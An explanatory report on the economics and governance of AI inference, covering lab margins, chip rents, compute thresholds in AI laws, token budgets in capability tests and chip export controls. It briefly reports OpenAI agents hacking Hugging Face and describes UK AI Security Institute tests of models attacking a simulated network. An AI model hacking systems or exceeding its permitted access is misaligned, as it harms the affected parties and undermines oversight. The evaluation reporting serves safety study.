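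Nvidia's chips and custom ones both need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. How fast a chip generates tokens depends on memory speed, and agents also need a lot of memory capacity. In the SemiAnalysis test of the DeepSeek model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Nearly all the input repeated earlier parts of the session. A chip whose key-value cache is full must fetch the earlier results from slower memory or recompute them.

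Quilici and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the B300, which has 50% more memory. The B300 system held about 43 million tokens of stored results and found what it needed there 91% of the time while serving 384 sessions at once. The B200 system held 22 million and found what it needed 73% of the time while serving 196. But the B300 costs more, so performance per dollar was similar, and the sellers of the extra memory captured much of its benefit.

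Memory makers don't depend on whether Nvidia or Google wins. Their risk is that models may need less memory. Qwen3.5, for example, replaces the usual attention mechanism in many of its layers with one whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### Do model companies make money on inference?

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore about 43%.

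Other estimates are lower. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate about 30% for the months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, and cite a reported 33% for the whole year. They count the cost of serving free users, which OpenAI may book partly as marketing, but leave out the share of revenue OpenAI paid Microsoft, which standard accounting would include.

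Press reports make it possible to roughly reconcile the figures. They put inference for paying users at about $4.5 billion. Adding about $2.6 billion for Microsoft's share gives $7.1 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. If those two items do make up the cost of revenue, OpenAI's margin was about a third after all its inference, including for free users, and would be about 13% after also deducting Microsoft's share. However, OpenAI booked little of its payments to Microsoft as marketing, which counts against this explanation because most of the inference for free users would have had to come from other suppliers.

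A positive gross margin isn't enough to recover R&D spending if models go out of date quickly. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's launch, then made about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the R&D spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months of GPT-5's launch.

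They still think AI companies could well become profitable. Some of the R&D behind GPT-5 will help later models, advertising could earn OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year, and companies with few competitors often make high profits. All three write for Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's amended share-sale filing makes it possible to track how much the company earns for each dollar it spends on compute:

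| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | $4.5 billion or more | $2.58 at most |
| July–September | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

The second-quarter row assumes that Anthropic spent at least as much on compute in that quarter as in the first. The true figure was probably above $1.82, since Anthropic went from a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter to an operating profit of $974 million in the second. These ratios include compute for research as well as for customers, so they aren't gross margins.

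The third-quarter decline came largely from the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If Anthropic paid 50% more for it than it would have under long contracts, long contracts would have raised revenue per dollar of compute to about $2.07. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the quarter's operating loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

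Chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, so Phillips considers sustained profits unlikely any time soon. But these trends don't by themselves mean that providers lose money, because the cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour. If rent rises 40% and output doubles, each token costs 30% less. SemiAnalysis found that B300 chips did 12 times as much work per dollar as H100s on one model.

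Anthropic's long-term commitments are a better reason for doubt. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for these commitments. Continued exponential growth would make that easy, but Anthropic could struggle if demand for its coding agent is close to saturation. Comparisons with OpenAI also overstate Anthropic's relative revenue, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share.

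### Cloud companies and falling rents

Cloud companies earn money whether customers train models or run them, but they pay for chips long before customers pay to use them. Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, so that cash flow would have to grow by about a fifth to cover the investment. The spending reduces cash immediately but profits only gradually, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years.

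Demand has so far given Google reason to keep building. Its cloud revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and its backlog of signed orders nearly quadrupled, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). But the value of that backlog depends on customers fulfilling their orders, and Anthropic alone has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud.

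Doubts about demand grew at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The Chinese news agency 财联社, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relayed its main figures. Days later, a TechCrunch article, which Сизов (2026) carried in Ukrainian as *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, found that hourly rents were holding up. The two accounts measure different things:

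| Rent | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, multi-year contracts | a few weeks to late November | down 30–40% |
| SpaceX's small clusters of Blackwell chips | November | from about $15 an hour to $10–12 |
| B200, on demand, Ornn index | November 8–24 | down 8.8% |
| B200, hourly, Ornn index | three months to early December | from $6.38 to $8.92 |
| B200, hourly, SemiAnalysis index | three months to early December | from $5.52 to $6.62 |

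Hourly rents reflect how scarce chips are today, while multi-year rents reflect what chip owners and renters expect over the contract. High hourly rents and falling long-term ones therefore suggest that they expect today's shortage to ease. Long-term rents fell partly because a US export order freed up chips that Chinese customers had been using. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers also reduced demand. Finn Puklowski, who runs the cloud company General Compute, estimated that about a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut.

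Some of the surplus came from training. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reported that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and explained that chips sit idle between training runs while startups keep paying rent. This idle capacity is weak evidence that demand for inference is falling. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

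For now, cloud companies can recover the cost of a chip in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At Ornn's price, nine months of uninterrupted rental brings in about $59,000 per chip. At SemiAnalysis's lower price, earning the same sum takes a year, not counting electricity and idle time. A company that bought chips expecting today's rents to last would be in trouble if long-term contracts stayed 30% to 40% lower.

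Nvidia shares that risk, because it has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. Lower rents would also put pressure on its prices. The bank Mizuho estimated that a price cut of 4% to 13% would reduce Nvidia's earnings per share in fiscal 2029 by about 6% to 18%. Model companies that rent most of their chips would gain from cheaper compute, unless they had already locked in today's prices for years.

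## Do rules based on training compute and chip speed still work?

Governments use computing power to decide which AI models and chips to regulate. Laws in Europe and the United States place duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute, and American export rules restrict sales to China of chips above a set arithmetic speed. Governments chose these limits when a model's ability depended mainly on its training and arithmetic speed was a good guide to a chip's usefulness. Inference scaling makes both assumptions less reliable.

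### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Compute threshold | Compute that counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | in force since January 2026 |
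| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | much the same as California | takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

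California's law requires any developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state a risk assessment, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

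New York amended its law in early 2026 to bring it close to California's. The amended law uses the same revenue test but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The EU and California count inference toward training compute when it produces training data or forms part of reinforcement learning, though California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data by name. Neither counts the compute that customers use after release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers. A company that runs someone else's small open model with an enormous inference budget therefore has no duties under either law.

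### How a model below the threshold could match one above it

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for regulating AI with training compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check that estimate. A high threshold also spares small companies, because only rich ones can afford such large runs.

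In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that training compute no longer determines what a model can do if the model answers better when it uses more compute per question. If extra inference can also replace training, a model trained with less compute than the legal threshold can perform like one trained with more. The first model stays exempt because the laws don't count inference after release.

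In a revised version, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. The example depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ord cites the estimate that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Multiplying inference by 10,000 means applying that rate four times:

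- At 3 to 1, the model performs as if it had 81 times more training, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but below California's.
- At 5.6 to 1, it reaches the 10^27 in Ord's example.
- At 10 to 1, it reaches 10^28.

MIRI's comparison of models on graduate-level science questions implies a rate of about 7 to 1. Ord's example is plausible where that rate holds over the whole range, but often the rate doesn't hold that far, because performance tends to stop improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. Developers keep raising that limit, however, and Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

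Cost also limits the problem. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times more inference costs $100. A company couldn't offer that to millions of users, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might need only a few answers. Inference scaling therefore weakens thresholds much more for misuse that depends on a small number of hard questions than for harms that require running a model at scale.

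Ord later softened his conclusion. In the original abstract, he warned that rapid growth in inference after a model's release would "derail" governance through compute thresholds. In the revised version, he wrote that it would "complicate" the use of these thresholds, and he doesn't think governments should necessarily abandon them.

### Anthropic's models and California's threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. It therefore covers roughly the same compute that California counts.

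These Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, which the word "most" allows. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the larger Fable and Mythos models had probably exceeded it. California requires a report for each new frontier model, but Anthropic wouldn't have to produce one for models below the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be exempt in California but presumed risky in Europe.

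This is strong evidence that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations no longer picks out the leading models, but it isn't evidence for Ord's explanation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. That would make the threshold less useful even if no one used more inference. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years.

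Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that rising investment could push many more models over the threshold. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also includes a finding by legislators that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

### A first filter, and what could replace it

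Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would then choose safeguards using other evidence. A filter can make some errors, but it has to catch most of the models that matter. Europe's filter still seems to do this better than California's.

Large-scale inference also needs many chips. If a model needs 100 times more compute per task, the same data center can run only a hundredth as many copies. Governments could therefore monitor large deployments as well as large training runs. This would be difficult because inference, unlike training, can be spread across many smaller data centers and providers, as Ord points out.

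The California Department of Technology must decide whether to recommend a change in its first annual recommendations to the legislature, due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, but a limit on inference would do badly because no developer knows before release how long customers will run its model on a problem. The department can't change the threshold itself. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

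Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover more reasoning models, but nearly every leading model now reasons, so it could amount to lowering the threshold a hundredfold.

Regulators could instead test what models can do. The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't measure how much a model gains from reinforcement learning or from longer thinking, so it doesn't solve the problem that Ord describes.

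Spending is easier to measure than compute. A Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, has no compute threshold. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a rule covers a company's small models as well as its large ones, but it would miss a newcomer that matched the leaders while spending less than these thresholds.

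Other proposals apply to R&D compute as a whole. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every workload by chip-hours and limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that companies could cheat under the basic version, but estimate that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

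California may try something similar. In November 2026 the state's experts recommended independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap AI that designs its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A bill introduced in December would limit the share of compute that five leading labs can use for such self-improvement, according to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026).

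Caps of this kind would make the distinction between inference and R&D a legal one. A company close to its limit would want to count its researchers' coding agents as ordinary inference. The caps could also raise inference's share of compute directly, by leaving companies with chips they are allowed to use only for customers or safety work.

Changing which developers a law covers doesn't settle which incidents they must report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

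### Why test results depend on the inference budget

A rule based on capability needs reliable tests, and inference scaling makes test results harder to interpret. A score describes a model working with a particular token budget, set of tools and prompt. If a user later gives the model a larger budget, better tools or a better prompt, it may do things it failed to do in testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured this in a March 2026 study of cyberattacks. It built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

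Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. The increase required money but no special skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, less than a third of the attack, with 10 million tokens and about 16 steps, or half, with 100 million. A tester's report of what the model could do would therefore have depended on the token budget.

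Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

Testers can report scores at several budgets to show whether performance is still rising. If it is, the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has advised developers to leave a safety margin for improvements in tools and prompting made after a test. Ord wants regulators to assume large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

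This makes testing more expensive. Ten attempts of 100 million tokens each add up to a billion tokens for one task, and a developer has to test many tasks before each release. A sensible budget would depend on the threat. For a cyberattack worth millions of dollars, testers should assume that an attacker will pay for far more tokens than an ordinary customer.

### Why the H20 suited inference

Export controls have a similar weakness. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a license, as did some chips scoring at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if they packed enough computing power into a small area.

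Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368. But the rules put no limit on the speed of a chip's memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100:

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Export-control score | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
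| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 3.35 TB | 4.0 TB | 4.8 TB |
| Ceiling for one user, 70 GB model | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |

When a chip serves one user, its maximum speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights. That is 4,000 / 70 = 57 for the H20 and 3,350 / 70 = 48 for the H100. The H20's maximum is 19% higher, even though it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

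The H20 loses its advantage over the H100 when serving many users with short texts. With one-byte weights, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, compared with 295 for the H100. It falls behind the H100 at about 44 users. The H20 is also much slower at processing long prompts.

The H20 again has the advantage on long texts, because they need large key-value caches. After loading the model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for caches and an H100 has 10. If each user needs one gigabyte, the H20 can serve 26 users at once and the H100 can serve 10. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory and generate one token for each user, so the H20 produces roughly 1,080 tokens a second and the H100 about 420. Operators can avoid much of this difference by splitting the model across several chips.

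The speed limit therefore held back pre-training much more than it held back reasoning models or the reinforcement learning that produces them.

### From the H20 ban to sales of the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip link speed, so officials had recognized the gap in the 2023 rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

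The government reversed course in July and said it would grant licenses. In August, Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, so Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. A rule issued in January 2026 let officials consider licenses case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. The rule also required sellers to have the chips tested in the United States, screen their customers, and limit sales to China to half of the product's US sales.

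The rule treated memory bandwidth as a measure of a chip's value, which the 2023 rules had not. But it set the limit so high that a Chinese buyer could get a chip better than the H20 at both training and inference. By the 70-gigabyte calculation, the H200 serves one user 20% faster than the H20, and it does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast.

Supporters of chip sales to China, including Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market and the money to improve its chips, and that Chinese developers would write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, and the revenue-sharing deals gave the U.S. government a financial interest too.

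Opponents replied that China would build its own chips whatever Nvidia sold, and that China's immediate problem was a shortage of computing power. After DeepSeek released R1, Heim argued that limited access to chips would still restrict how widely Chinese companies could deploy their models, however efficient those models were. Anthropic has also argued for strict controls, though it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such controls.

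The opponents have the better argument about inference. If capability increasingly depends on compute used after training, each additional chip can improve answers, serve more users or run more agents. The argument about Huawei concerns the longer term, and it is weaker because Beijing is already steering its companies towards domestic chips for its own reasons.

Limits on sales also don't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting suits inference well because a company can spread the work over several data centers. But the export order that helped lower long-term rental prices in November did take some chips away from Chinese customers.
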